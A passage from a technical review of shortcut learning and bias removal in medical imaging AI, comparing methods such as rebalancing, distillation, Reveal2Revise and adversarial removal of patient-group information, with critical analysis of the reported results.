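| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 80 | 54 | 94 | 55 |
| Mutual information | 80 | 52 | 91 | 53 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy with rebalancing | 73 | 60 | 85 | 96 |

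Ordinary training had reduced each 102,400-pixel X-ray to two numbers meant to represent the disease, effusion. The classifier used these numbers to identify the patient's sex correctly in 85% of cases, but effusion in only 68%. A small representation can therefore still hold much of the shortcut.

Keeping information about sex could help the network predict the training labels. The best networks recognised effusion with about 80% accuracy. Sex was recognisable in about 90% of X-rays and matched the label in 95% of the training images, so a network that used only sex would have predicted the label correctly in roughly 86% of them. These are the conditions of Ahuja and colleagues' counterexample, in which an information bottleneck selects the shortcut.

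The experiment limited the length of the representation rather than the information in it, so it did not directly test the information bottleneck. Even under ordinary training, the encoder also had to represent sex in the other pair of numbers, a task that ordinary diagnostic models do not have. This may have made it easier for sex to leak into the disease pair.

Rebalancing left much of the shortcut in the representation. On the digits, the classifier could predict stroke thickness with 84% accuracy after rebalancing, compared with 80% after ordinary training. Rebalancing still raised the inverted AUROC from 88% to 97%, because a head can ignore information that its representation contains. For instance, if the two numbers in the representation place each image on a map, the disease may vary from left to right and the shortcut from top to bottom. The head can then use the left-to-right position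 alone.

The information about the shortcut that remains in the representation may not affect the diagnosis as long as developers keep the original head. But if another hospital attaches a new head to the encoder and trains it on its own images, that head can learn the shortcut from the remaining information.

Maximum mean discrepancy with rebalancing failed to separate the disease from the filter on the retinal scans, as its definition would suggest. The filter could be predicted from the disease pair with 96% accuracy, and drusen could be predicted from the filter pair with 80% accuracy. Müller and Berens suggest that the measure is sensitive to the features' distribution. The simpler explanation is that it rewards the two pairs for resembling each other.

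### Several shortcuts at once

Hospital images usually contain more than one shortcut. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends the mutual information method to several shortcuts. Its encoder gives the main task one part of the representation and each shortcut its own part. A single estimator then measures how much information the main part contains about all the others together.

The first task was to tell younger from older people in brain scans, with the person's sex and the study that supplied the scan as shortcuts. The second was to detect pleural effusion in X-rays, with sex and age as shortcuts. Each shortcut matched the label in 90% of training images. The table gives accuracy in percent. "One shortcut removed" is the average accuracy of two networks, each of which removed a different shortcut.

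| Method | Brain, same link | Brain, inverted | Brain, balanced | X-ray, same link | X-ray, inverted | X-ray, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3 | 27.2 | 70.2 | 82.6 | 42.6 | 64.0 |
| Rebalancing | 91.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 77.7 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| One shortcut removed | 74.4 | 45.7 | 58.9 | 87.2 | 51.0 | 71.4 |
| Both shortcuts removed | 84.2 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 86.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

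Removing only one of the two shortcuts helped very little, and those networks did no better than guessing on the inverted tests. This is the clearest evidence in these trials that removing one shortcut is not enough when developers overlook a second that carries the same information.

The advantage over rebalancing is much less clear. Fay and colleagues stress that their method was the most accurate on the inverted brain scans, but its lead of 0.9 percentage points amounts to about five of the 538 scans. On the balanced scans, rebalancing was ahead by almost five percentage points. The researchers also object that rebalancing took longer because it more than tripled the number of training images.

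Their method also needs two extra components to stop the easy shortcut tasks from dominating the training. Without them, accuracy on brain scans with the original link fell to 46.3%, so the penalty had removed information about age along with the shortcuts.

Rebalancing may fail sooner as the number of shortcuts grows. One yes-or-no shortcut gives four combinations of shortcut and disease to balance, but three give 16, and some of those may contain very few patients. Fay and colleagues tested three shortcuts, adding the presence of any other disease to sex and age. They strengthened only the disease's link with sex and left the other two links as they occurred in the archive. Their method was 70.2% accurate on the inverted test and rebalancing was 69.4% accurate, so rebalancing still did almost as well. Some of the information about other diseases may have been worth keeping, because heart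 failure can cause both an effusion and other visible abnormalities.

### Learning from a small clean dataset

Boland and colleagues train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut, then use it to guide a "student" network that learns from a much larger set containing the shortcut. This avoids having to label every image for the shortcut. Small classifiers attached to the inner layers of both networks make predictions, and training penalizes differences between the student's and the teacher's predictions at each layer. Ordinary knowledge distillation compares only the final predictions.

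The researchers guided the inner layers because shortcuts can take effect early. When they added faint noise to every image of a sick patient, a network became overconfident from its first layers, whereas a small square in the image made it overconfident only in later layers.

The main experiment trained networks to detect pneumothorax in about 2,900 X-rays from CheXpert. The planted shortcut appeared in every positive image and no negative image in the student's data, but was equally common in positive and negative test images. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

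| Training | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted shortcut | 70.9 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary training with the shortcut | 48.9 | 53.3 | 55.4 |
| Teacher guides the final prediction only | 60.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Teacher also guides the inner layers | 68.9 | 74.7 | 76.1 |

The student did almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. On X-rays from another hospital, it scored between 73.3% and 76.3%, compared with 73.7% for that network. Noise remained the hardest case, even with guidance. The share of sick patients the student detected differed by 38 percentage points between images with and without noise, compared with 13 points for the network trained without noise.

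The teacher used a fifth of the original training images. Smaller sets also helped, and 56 images were enough for a substantial benefit on skin lesions. But the set has to be very clean. The student did worse when noise or the fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive images, though the random square, which is harder to find, did little damage even at 15%. Boland and colleagues therefore recommend removing the most conspicuous features first, including treatment devices.

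Their own teacher may not have met that standard. Its training images lacked the planted marks, but they came from CheXpert, where many pneumothorax patients have drains. If the teacher had learned to rely on drains, the student would have learned to do the same. The main comparisons also leave out the teacher, so it is unclear how much the student gained from the larger dataset.

### Finding the shortcut inside the model

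Developers may not know which shortcuts to keep out of a clean dataset. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe Reveal2Revise, a procedure that searches a trained network for shortcuts and then corrects it. The search groups images by which parts of the network contributed most to the diagnosis. A medical expert then looks through unusual groups to decide whether the images in each share a shortcut.

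Once the expert has found some examples, a simple classifier learns to separate them from other images by the activity in one of the network's layers. Its weights define a direction in the representation. If *a*(*x*) is the list of numbers for image *x* and *h* is the direction, the score

*s* = *h* · *a*(*x*)

is high when the shortcut is probably present. The expert checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels, and repeats the process with a better direction.

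This saves a lot of labelling if the researchers choose the right layer. For pacemakers, which are more common in X-rays of people with enlarged hearts, the score from one layer ranked images with a pacemaker above those without in 98% of comparisons. The score from an earlier layer did so in 70%. The search also found pacemakers that were missing from the existing records.

Pahde and colleagues found real shortcuts, such as rulers and plasters, in photographs of skin, but they measured how well their corrections worked using shortcuts they added themselves. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of melanoma images, a timestamp to 10% of endoscopy images with disease, and extra brightness to 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart. They then made the same changes to test images of every class.

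| Planted mark | Accuracy without the mark | Accuracy with the mark | With the mark, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle (skin) | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| Timestamp (endoscopy) | 97% | 60% | 92% |
| Brightness (X-ray) | 81% | 42% | 76% |

The correction in the table subtracts the shortcut's direction from the representation whenever the score suggests that the shortcut is present. It requires no retraining and left the accuracy on unmarked images unchanged. But subtracting the direction from every image drastically reduced one X-ray network's accuracy on unmarked images, probably because the direction for brightness also contained signs of disease.

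These results also show that a mark can do harm even if it provides little information about the diagnosis on average. If half the patients are sick, and a mark appears in 10% of the sick patients' images and in none of the others, it provides only about 0.05 bits per image. But every image with the mark comes from a sick patient, so a network can learn to rely on the mark completely when it is present.

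A search for unusual groups can miss the most widespread shortcuts. When the researchers planted a signal in half of the heart recordings with one disease, the search missed it because the affected recordings looked typical of that disease. A different tool, which sorts a network's diagnoses into their main patterns, found the signal. Where most pneumothorax patients have chest drains, a search for unusual groups might well pick out the patients without them.

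### A language model that looks for chest drains

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to do part of the expert's job. Their medical experiment used 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Half showed a pneumothorax with a drain and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. An existing encoder turned each X-ray into 768 numbers. The researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only the head on the labels.

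The search for the shortcut had three steps:

1. A separate network broke the encoder's output down into 12,288 features, each of which responded to something fairly specific. The researchers kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without.
2. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described what each feature responded to and scored it from 0 to 10. One version of the instructions asked about tubes and similar devices. Another asked only whether the feature was something other than evidence of a pneumothorax.
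3. The researchers used the features with high scores to find up to eight directions in the representation, and penalised the head for relying on them.

With the more general instructions, the language model picked out drains, heart monitor leads, printed text and image borders. Although it had no labels for drains, the eight directions almost completely contained the direction that the researchers calculated from drain labels.

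The test set had 25 patients for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and the researchers reported accuracy for the worst-performing group. Ordinary training scored 33.3%. A head trained on balanced data scored 56.0%, which is still not much better than random guessing. The heads guided by the language model matched or exceeded that score in several cases. The gain from ordinary training to the balanced head corresponds to about six patients, so small differences between the better methods mean little.

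Besides the language model's choice of features, two steps of the procedure needed a record, made by a person or another program, of which images contain drains. To calculate the directions, Fel and colleagues applied the chosen features to 600 further X-rays, selected so that drains were equally common in sick and healthy patients. They then used the worst group's accuracy on 100 validation patients to choose the number of directions and the other settings.

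### Shortcuts that nobody has named

The methods differ most in what developers have to know before they start.

| Method | What developers need |
|---|---|
| Rebalancing, splitting or an adversary | The name of the shortcut and a record of it for every training image |
| Removing several shortcuts (Fay and colleagues) | The same for every shortcut |
| Specialist teacher (Boland and colleagues) | A small set of images without the shortcut |
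| Reveal2Revise (Pahde and colleagues) | An expert who recognises the shortcut in examples |
| Language model (Fel and colleagues) | No name in advance, but some images with the shortcut recorded |

Choosing the settings can require further knowledge, because validation images that contain the shortcut can lead to the choice of a penalty that is too weak, as they did with the coloured digits. For X-rays and skin lesions, Boland and colleagues had validation images in which the shortcut did not predict the label. They also tested their method on simulated brain scans whose validation set contained the same shortcut as the training set. The method still reduced the gap in detection between patients with and without the shortcut, but did not close it.

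*CROCODILE* (Carloni, Tsaftaris and Colantonio, 2024) describes a method that needs only the name of the collection each image came from. It trains a network with two branches, one to detect eight abnormalities in chest X-rays and one to identify the collection. Each branch separates the features it uses from those it should ignore. Training encourages the features that help to detect disease to match those that do not help to identify the collection. The disease predictions must also stay the same when a patient's ignored features are replaced with another patient's.

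The researchers trained the network on three collections and tested it on a fourth, where its average AUROC was 76.1%, compared with 64.7% for an ordinary network. Most of that difference is probably unrelated to shortcuts, because the ordinary network was also about 11 points behind on images from the three training collections. From the training collections to the fourth, AUROC fell by 8.3 points for the ordinary network and 7.9 for the new one. An earlier method that separates features without using the names of the collections scored 75.4% on the fourth, so the names and the other additions added at most 0.7 points.

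The approach of Carloni and colleagues could help with side markers or a scanner's contrast, which differ between collections. It is less suited to chest drains. If drains are about as common in every collection and look much the same, they do not help identify the collection, and the model may learn to use them as signs of disease.

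## Removing information about patient groups

Developers may want to remove a patient's sex, age or race from a representation, either to stop the model from using it as a shortcut or to make diagnoses equally accurate for every group. They often do this with an adversary. Whether removal makes diagnoses fairer depends on why group and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, and on which patients the model will be used on.

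### Recognising race in medical images

Age and sex leave visible traces in many scans, but radiologists have generally assumed that race does not. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested this by training networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they regard as a social category, not a biological one. The networks recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 98% to 99% on chest X-rays from three US collections, and 96% to 98% on collections not used for training. Other networks scored 96% on chest CT scans and 81% on mammograms.

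In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues showed 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging. The radiologists judged patients' sex fairly well but did barely better than guessing on race. By contrast, a simple classifier attached to CheXzero, a foundation model trained on X-rays and their written reports, recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 78%.

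Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations for how the networks predict race and ruled out most of them. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 55%, and the patient's recorded diseases with at most 61%. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 65%. Networks did about as well when all their training images came from one type of equipment or one hospital site. However, the score fell to 75% after training on data in which diseases were equally common across races, though balancing the diseases may also have left fewer training images.

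Information about race was also very hard to remove. The researchers filtered some X-rays until only fine detail remained and the radiologists among them could not tell that the pictures were X-rays, yet networks still recognised race well. In most cases, networks recognised race nearly as well from one-ninth of the image as from the whole. Developers therefore cannot crop race out of an X-ray as they might crop out a metal token.

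Heart ultrasound may be different. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos at more than one institution. They predicted race less accurately, and this ability did not transfer well between institutions. They seemed to predict race from known confounders.

A diagnostic network can encode race without being trained on race labels. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study by Gichoya and colleagues, the researchers trained a network only to detect disease, froze its encoder and added a new head to predict race, which reached an AUROC of 86%. The original head could therefore have used race as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show that it did. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) stress this difference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected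 characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* and describe it as unclear how to establish whether a model uses the information.

### Three sources of bias in a dataset

Jones and colleagues identify three basic ways a dataset can be biased. In each, group features contain information about the label that the disease features do not. In the table, *A* is the patient's group, *Z* the true condition, *Y* the recorded label and *X*<sub>Z</sub> the disease features.

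| Source of bias | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the disease looks, P(*X*<sub>Z</sub> \| *Z*, *A*) | Doctors diagnose women later, so their disease looks more advanced |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is, P(*Z* \| *A*) | A larger share of the men in the dataset are sick |
| Annotation | How people label the disease, P(*Y* \| *Z*, *A*) | Doctors more often overlook the disease in one group |

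When a disease is more common in one sex, information about a patient's sex is useful to a model. Suppose, for example, that a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, that 20% of the men and 5% of the women are sick, and that a faint shadow appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. A man with the shadow then has a 50% chance of being sick, and a woman with the shadow has a 17% chance. A model without information about sex would estimate 36% for both.

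The right answer depends on where the difference came from. If the disease really is four times as common in men, the model that uses the patient's sex is right, and 36% is too low for men and too high for women. But if the hospital happened to collect data from more sick men, and 12.5% of both men and women in the clinic have the disease, 36% is right for everyone. The dataset looks the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it which answer is right, as with the lung edge and the drain.

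### Why removal is futile on the same kind of data

Jones and colleagues say that a representation from which developers have removed information about the patient group should be *effective* and *harmless*. It is effective if it lacks group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if, on the test data, it still holds as much information about the label as the image does. They argue that no representation can be both if the training and test data have the same distribution.

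They assume that ordinary training, given unlimited data, keeps the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest. This is close to what an ideal information bottleneck would do. With *X*<sub>A</sub> for the group features, the proof then runs as follows:

1. Removal can be effective only if ordinary training would have kept some group information. By the assumption, it does so only if group features help to predict the label once the disease features are known. In the training data, therefore, I(*Y*;*X*<sub>A</sub>|*X*<sub>Z</sub>) > 0.
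2. A representation that is independent of the group can depend only on the disease features, so it holds at most I(*Y*;*X*<sub>Z</sub>) bits about the label.
3. The whole image holds I(*Y*;*X*<sub>Z</sub>) + I(*Y*;*X*<sub>A</sub>|*X*<sub>Z</sub>) bits about the label. The representation can match this only if the second term is zero in the test data.
4. If both sets of data have the same distribution, the same quantity would have to be greater than zero and equal to zero, which is impossible.

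Removing information about patient groups therefore lowers accuracy when the data are biased, and when they are unbiased there is no such information to remove. One of these two cases always applies when developers split one archive at random into training and test images. Jones and colleagues use the theorem to explain why earlier comparisons of this kind found no consistent benefit over ordinary training.

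However, step 2 is not true in general. Suppose women have the disease exactly when a shadow is wider than 1 centimetre, men exactly when it is wider than 2 centimetres, and half of each sex is sick. An encoder could identify the patient's sex, apply the right limit and pass on only the diagnosis. The diagnosis would be independent of sex, even though the encoder used sex to reach it, and the head would still have all the information it needs. The theorem therefore does not rule out removing group information without harm when groups differ only in how the disease appears.

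That solution fails when the disease is more common in one group. In the benchmark by Müller and Berens, for example, the disease is predictive of the patient's sex, so removing information about sex also removes information about the disease. Removal can also never outperform ordinary training on unlimited data from the right patients, because it cannot add information to the image.

A model trained on few images may learn group features that are useless for diagnosis. Removing group information might then help by limiting the rules the model can learn. Jones and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it matters much for large networks trained on large datasets.

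### Results of 660 training runs

The theorem leaves open whether removal helps when the training data contain a bias that the test data lack. Jones and colleagues tested this on five public datasets: two of chest X-rays, two of skin photographs and one of retinal photographs. Some datasets recorded several attributes, such as age and sex, so there were eleven dataset-attribute pairs.

They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set. In each version they altered half of the sick patients in one group, such as women or patients aged 60 or over. They blurred these patients' images to create a difference in presentation, deleted the patients to create a difference in prevalence, or relabelled them as healthy to create a difference in annotation. They then compared ordinary training with training against an adversary that removes group information,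 and with training against a second adversary that removes it separately among the sick and the healthy. With three methods, four versions of the data, eleven pairs and five repetitions, they did 660 runs.

When the training and test data were both unaltered, removal left accuracy roughly unchanged or lowered it, for both groups in every pair. This agrees with the theorem. When the training data were biased and the test data were not, the result depended on the kind of bias:

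- With differences in presentation, removal raised accuracy for the affected group, provided that the network could easily recognise which group a patient belonged to.
- With differences in prevalence or annotation, it brought little benefit.
- Where the group was hard to recognise, it helped with none of the three and often made diagnoses substantially worse for both groups.

The second adversary produced the same pattern. Jones and colleagues suggest that when an attribute such as sex is hard to read from an image, the features that reveal it are entangled with those that reveal the disease, so removing one damages the other. Across the pairs, removal helped more when the group was easier to recognise (rank correlation of 0.56 for the affected group and 0.60 for the other).

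This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The six pairs with the most recognisable groups all came from the chest X-rays and the other five from the skin and retinal photographs, so something else about the skin and retinal datasets could explain why removal did worse on them. The researchers also used the same penalty strength throughout, which may suit a large X-ray collection but be too strong for a small set of retinal photographs.

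Blurring half of the sick women's images is also a rather artificial way to create a difference in presentation. A network can learn to associate the blur with disease in women, but the test images don't have it. Women whose doctors diagnose them late would differ from men in subtler ways, and those differences would probably still be present at another hospital.

The result for prevalence was poor, but an adversary did help in the benchmark by Müller and Berens, where sex was the shortcut. Sex matched the label in 95% of their training X-rays, a much stronger link than the one created by deleting half of the sick patients in one group. A weaker link is less useful for predicting the label, so the benefit of removing information about the group is less likely to outweigh the harm.

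Jones and colleagues point to a practical difficulty with all such tests. Developers need unbiased test data to check whether removal has worked, but if they had unbiased data, they could train on it and would not need removal.

### Fairness at one hospital and at others

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used real differences between hospitals instead of injected bias. The researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The models had to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, or to recognise X-rays with no abnormality. The training methods included ordinary training, rebalancing and adversarial removal.

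They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients whom the model wrongly passes as healthy. With ordinary training, this gap reached 30 percentage points between age groups. Models whose representations revealed more about a group tended to have larger gaps for that group. The correlation was 0.82 for recognising X-rays without abnormalities, with age as the attribute, and 0.59 for recognising collapsed lungs, with sex as the attribute. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* relies on the same kind of correlation to test for shortcuts.

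The remedies worked on new patients from the Boston hospital. Ordinary models detecting enlarged hearts had a gap of about 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial removal and a method that concentrates on the worst-served group could both close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

A small gap in Boston often did not predict a small gap at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere, using 16 combinations of task and attribute. When the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, they almost always were (a correlation of 0.98). In three combinations the correlation was positive but below 0.5, and in five it was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Diagnostic accuracy transferred much more reliably than fairness.

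One model, trained on CheXpert at Stanford, wrongly classified sick men and sick women there as healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 points. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. It was then 3.2 points higher for women, a gap that measuring fairness at Stanford could not have revealed.

The study also contains the best evidence in favour of removal. Yang and colleagues kept only models with a good AUROC in Boston and asked how a developer without outside data should choose among them. They measured the fairness gap of each choice in 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the patient group gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal had the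 smallest gaps.

The paper reports probabilities as low as 10<sup>−117</sup> that such differences arose by chance. A comparison of 42 values with 42 others cannot produce a figure that small, so it must come from the 1,000 resamples used to estimate uncertainty. The number of resamples does not show how many hospitals would have the same result. In *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased*, MIT describes the advantage of adversarial removal over the alternative as slight. Evidence on race is even more limited because CheXpert was the only outside dataset that included it.

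These results and those of Jones and colleagues could both be right. Jones and colleagues measured how accurate the diagnoses were in each group, while Yang and colleagues measured the difference between groups. That difference can shrink because the better-served group gets worse diagnoses, which researchers call levelling down. Yang and colleagues limited this by excluding models with a poor overall AUROC, but a model can keep its overall AUROC and still do worse for one group.

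Another drawback was that, for X-rays without abnormalities, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% probability of disease, about 30% are sick. When the attribute was age, the correlation between the fairness gap and the calibration difference was −0.85.

The example of the faint shadow shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose the disease really is more common in men, and doctors follow up every patient with a probability above 30%. A calibrated model that knows the patient's sex gives men with the shadow a probability of 50% and women with it 17%, so doctors miss a fifth of the sick men and all of the sick women. A model that cannot recognise sex gives everyone with the shadow 36%, so doctors miss a fifth of the sick patients of each sex. The error rates are now equal, but the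 probabilities are wrong for both sexes, and doctors follow up nearly five healthy women for every sick one.

### Gaps that remain after removal

Later work casts doubt on the idea that a model's ability to recognise a group explains its fairness gap. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple heads to detect ten findings from foundation models' representations of 230,697 Boston X-rays. They then subtracted from each representation the part that a linear formula could predict from one patient attribute, retrained the heads and measured the drop in diagnostic AUROC.

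| Attribute | AUROC for recognising it | Diagnostic AUROC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94.2% | Less than 0.1 points |
| Race (Black or white) | 83% | 0.15 points |
| Heart failure | 77.4% | 1.8 points |

Sex was the easiest attribute to recognise, but removing it caused the smallest loss. The loss depended mainly on how strongly an attribute correlated with the finding in the hospital's records. Heart failure causes fluid build-up and an enlarged heart, so removing information about it from a representation also removes signs of disease.

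Removing information about race barely improved fairness. The gap between the highest and lowest AUROC among four racial groups averaged 7.1 points before removal and 7.0 after. When the researchers also removed information about heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, which were associated with race, the gap grew to 7.9 points. They attribute the gap mostly to differences in how the findings looked and how common they were. Chance also contributes, because some groups were small. Averaged over all models and findings, the four groups' AUROCs ranged from 75.2% to 76.7%, so no group was consistently far behind.

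The method removed only the information that a linear formula could find. A small neural network could still predict race from what was left with an AUROC of 91%, and sex with an AUROC of 97%. The simple heads in the study could not have made much use of this remaining information, but a model might if a hospital retrained the whole network. Most of the evidence also comes from one hospital, where portable machines took 60% of the X-rays. A limited check on CheXpert gave similar results for race.

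These findings do not refute those of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who retrained whole networks and counted missed diagnoses at a fixed threshold. Two groups can have the same AUROC but very different error rates at the same threshold, as men and women do in the example of the shadow. Kim and colleagues also found larger gaps when they used a threshold, with false alarm rates differing by 14 to 17 percentage points for age and race.

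Foundation models can have large performance gaps between patient groups even without training on diagnostic labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared CheXzero with radiologists on 666 CheXpert X-rays. The model detected disease about as well as the radiologists, but the share of sick patients it missed differed more between groups than the share they missed. The comparison for race is uncertain because only about 36 of the X-rays were of Black patients, assuming the test set had the same racial mix as the whole collection.

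### The dispute over keeping or removing the information

The first argument for removal is that radiologists may be unable to catch errors based on race. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images would not be able to tell. They could notice that a model had highlighted a chest drain, but they cannot see race in an X-ray. A representation without race would prevent such errors even if nobody was checking for them. It may also be a sensible precaution for a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere, given the smaller average gaps that Yang, Zhang and colleagues found at outside hospitals.

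Gichoya and colleagues share this concern but doubt that removing the information will work. Their models could still detect patients' race after every reasonable degradation of the images they tried, so they think it may be impossible to isolate the information about race. They recommend looking for racial bias directly and designing models to produce equal outcomes. This requires records of patients' race, which they want more datasets to include. Only two of the six X-ray collections that Yang, Zhang and colleagues used had these records.

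In *An intentional approach to managing bias in embedding models* (2024), Kiraly, Park and colleagues from Google and elsewhere argue that general-purpose encoders, such as foundation models, should ideally keep as much information as the original images contain. They say removing information about race or sex would give an encoder "a veneer of technical neutrality", while a diagnostic model built on it could still be biased or work badly. They would leave correcting bias to whoever builds the model for a specific task, and they ask for a diverse team to test that model on the full range of patients it is meant for.

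This division of labour makes sense because the same attribute can be a shortcut for one task and useful for another, and the encoder's developers cannot know which tasks it will be used for. But it puts the burden on hospitals and small companies, which may have few patients from some groups or no record of race. The features they receive do contain information that they could misuse. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports that, across 127,118 X-rays, the features of one foundation model separated patients by sex and race more clearly than those of a network trained on CheXpert.

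In *Fair Diagnosis*, Tian, He and colleagues (2024) propose removing only part of the information about patient groups. A patient's group can affect a prediction indirectly, because the disease is more common in that group, or directly, through the patient's appearance in the image. To reduce the direct effect, their method alters the image so that, among patients with the same diagnosis, it reveals as little as possible about the group. On CheXpert, the difference between groups in the share of sick patients detected fell from 5.1 to 1.0 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed (85.9% to 85.8%). On MIMIC-CXR, the difference fell from 5.1 to 2.0 points and accuracy from 85.5% to 84.3%.

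The compromise allows for real differences between groups in how common a disease is, but not in how it looks. If a disease looks different in women because of their anatomy, that is a direct effect of sex on the image, which the method is designed to hide. The method's goal also resembles that of the second adversary in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and that adversary did no better than the first.

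Jones and colleagues treat every group difference as spurious in order to study removal, but they acknowledge that some have known physiological causes. Someone with medical knowledge therefore has to examine each difference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, for which sex is a direct cause, and suggest that a model should rely on such an attribute as much as its true effect justifies. Race is harder because it may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and that effect can vary between places and over time. A model that learned the effect correctly in Boston could therefore be wrong about patients of the same race in another city, or in Boston ten years later.

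## Evidence from clinical records

Clinical records list a patient's age, blood tests and past illnesses as separate, named variables. Researchers can therefore hand-pick the variables that cause an outcome, train a model on those alone, and test whether it works better on new patients. They cannot do this directly with the pixels of an X-ray.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one model, a set of readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care,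 where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also leads doctors to treat the patient more aggressively. The records did not include the treatment, so the models learned only the combined effect on the risk of death. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of patients without asthma die, compared with 5% of asthmatics in intensive care and 20% of asthmatics treated at home. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly gives asthmatics a risk of 5%, but a doctor who sends them home because of that figure raises their risk to 20%.

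Restricting the model to causes would not have prevented this, because asthma is a cause of death from pneumonia. Nor is the treatment a confounder, since asthma influences it. The doctor needs to know the risk if the patient stays at home,

P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)),

and records of asthmatics in intensive care don't contain that information. Data from more hospitals might not have helped either. The original records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states, and Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, describe intensive care for these patients as the existing policy across hospitals. As with a shared guideline on chest drains, neither an external test nor the invariance requirement would then reveal the problem.

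The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 86% on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma but could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned, for instance about pregnant women.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up separate contributions from each variable and from a few pairs of variables. Doctors can inspect each contribution as a graph, then delete or redraw it. Its AUROC was 85.8%, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also get earlier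 or more aggressive care. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded urea nitrogen blood test result, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy.

### Causal variables compared with all variables

Nastl and Hardt tested the proposal on 16 prediction tasks, eight of them about health. Each task had one or more environments for training and another for testing. The researchers used published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner to classify the variables:

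- *Causal* variables almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them.
- *Arguably causal* variables include all of these, plus others that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
- *Anticausal* variables are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

For diabetes, former smoking is causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also increase weight. Heart disease is anticausal, meaning that it is an effect of diabetes. The table shows the number of variables in each set for the health tasks.

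| Outcome | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Readmission to hospital | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Lead exposure in children | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Use of medical services | 218 | 129 | 20 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training and test environments. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less from training to test than that of the causal models. The causal models' accuracy fell less only in the task of predicting death in hospital, and that was because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

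The smallest causal sets were a weak form of the proposal. In seven tasks, models restricted to them did little more than give the most common answer. For death in hospital, the causal variables were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, which indicate almost nothing about how ill a patient is. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison, but they did not help either. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using them had a fall in accuracy indistinguishable from that of models using the full set.

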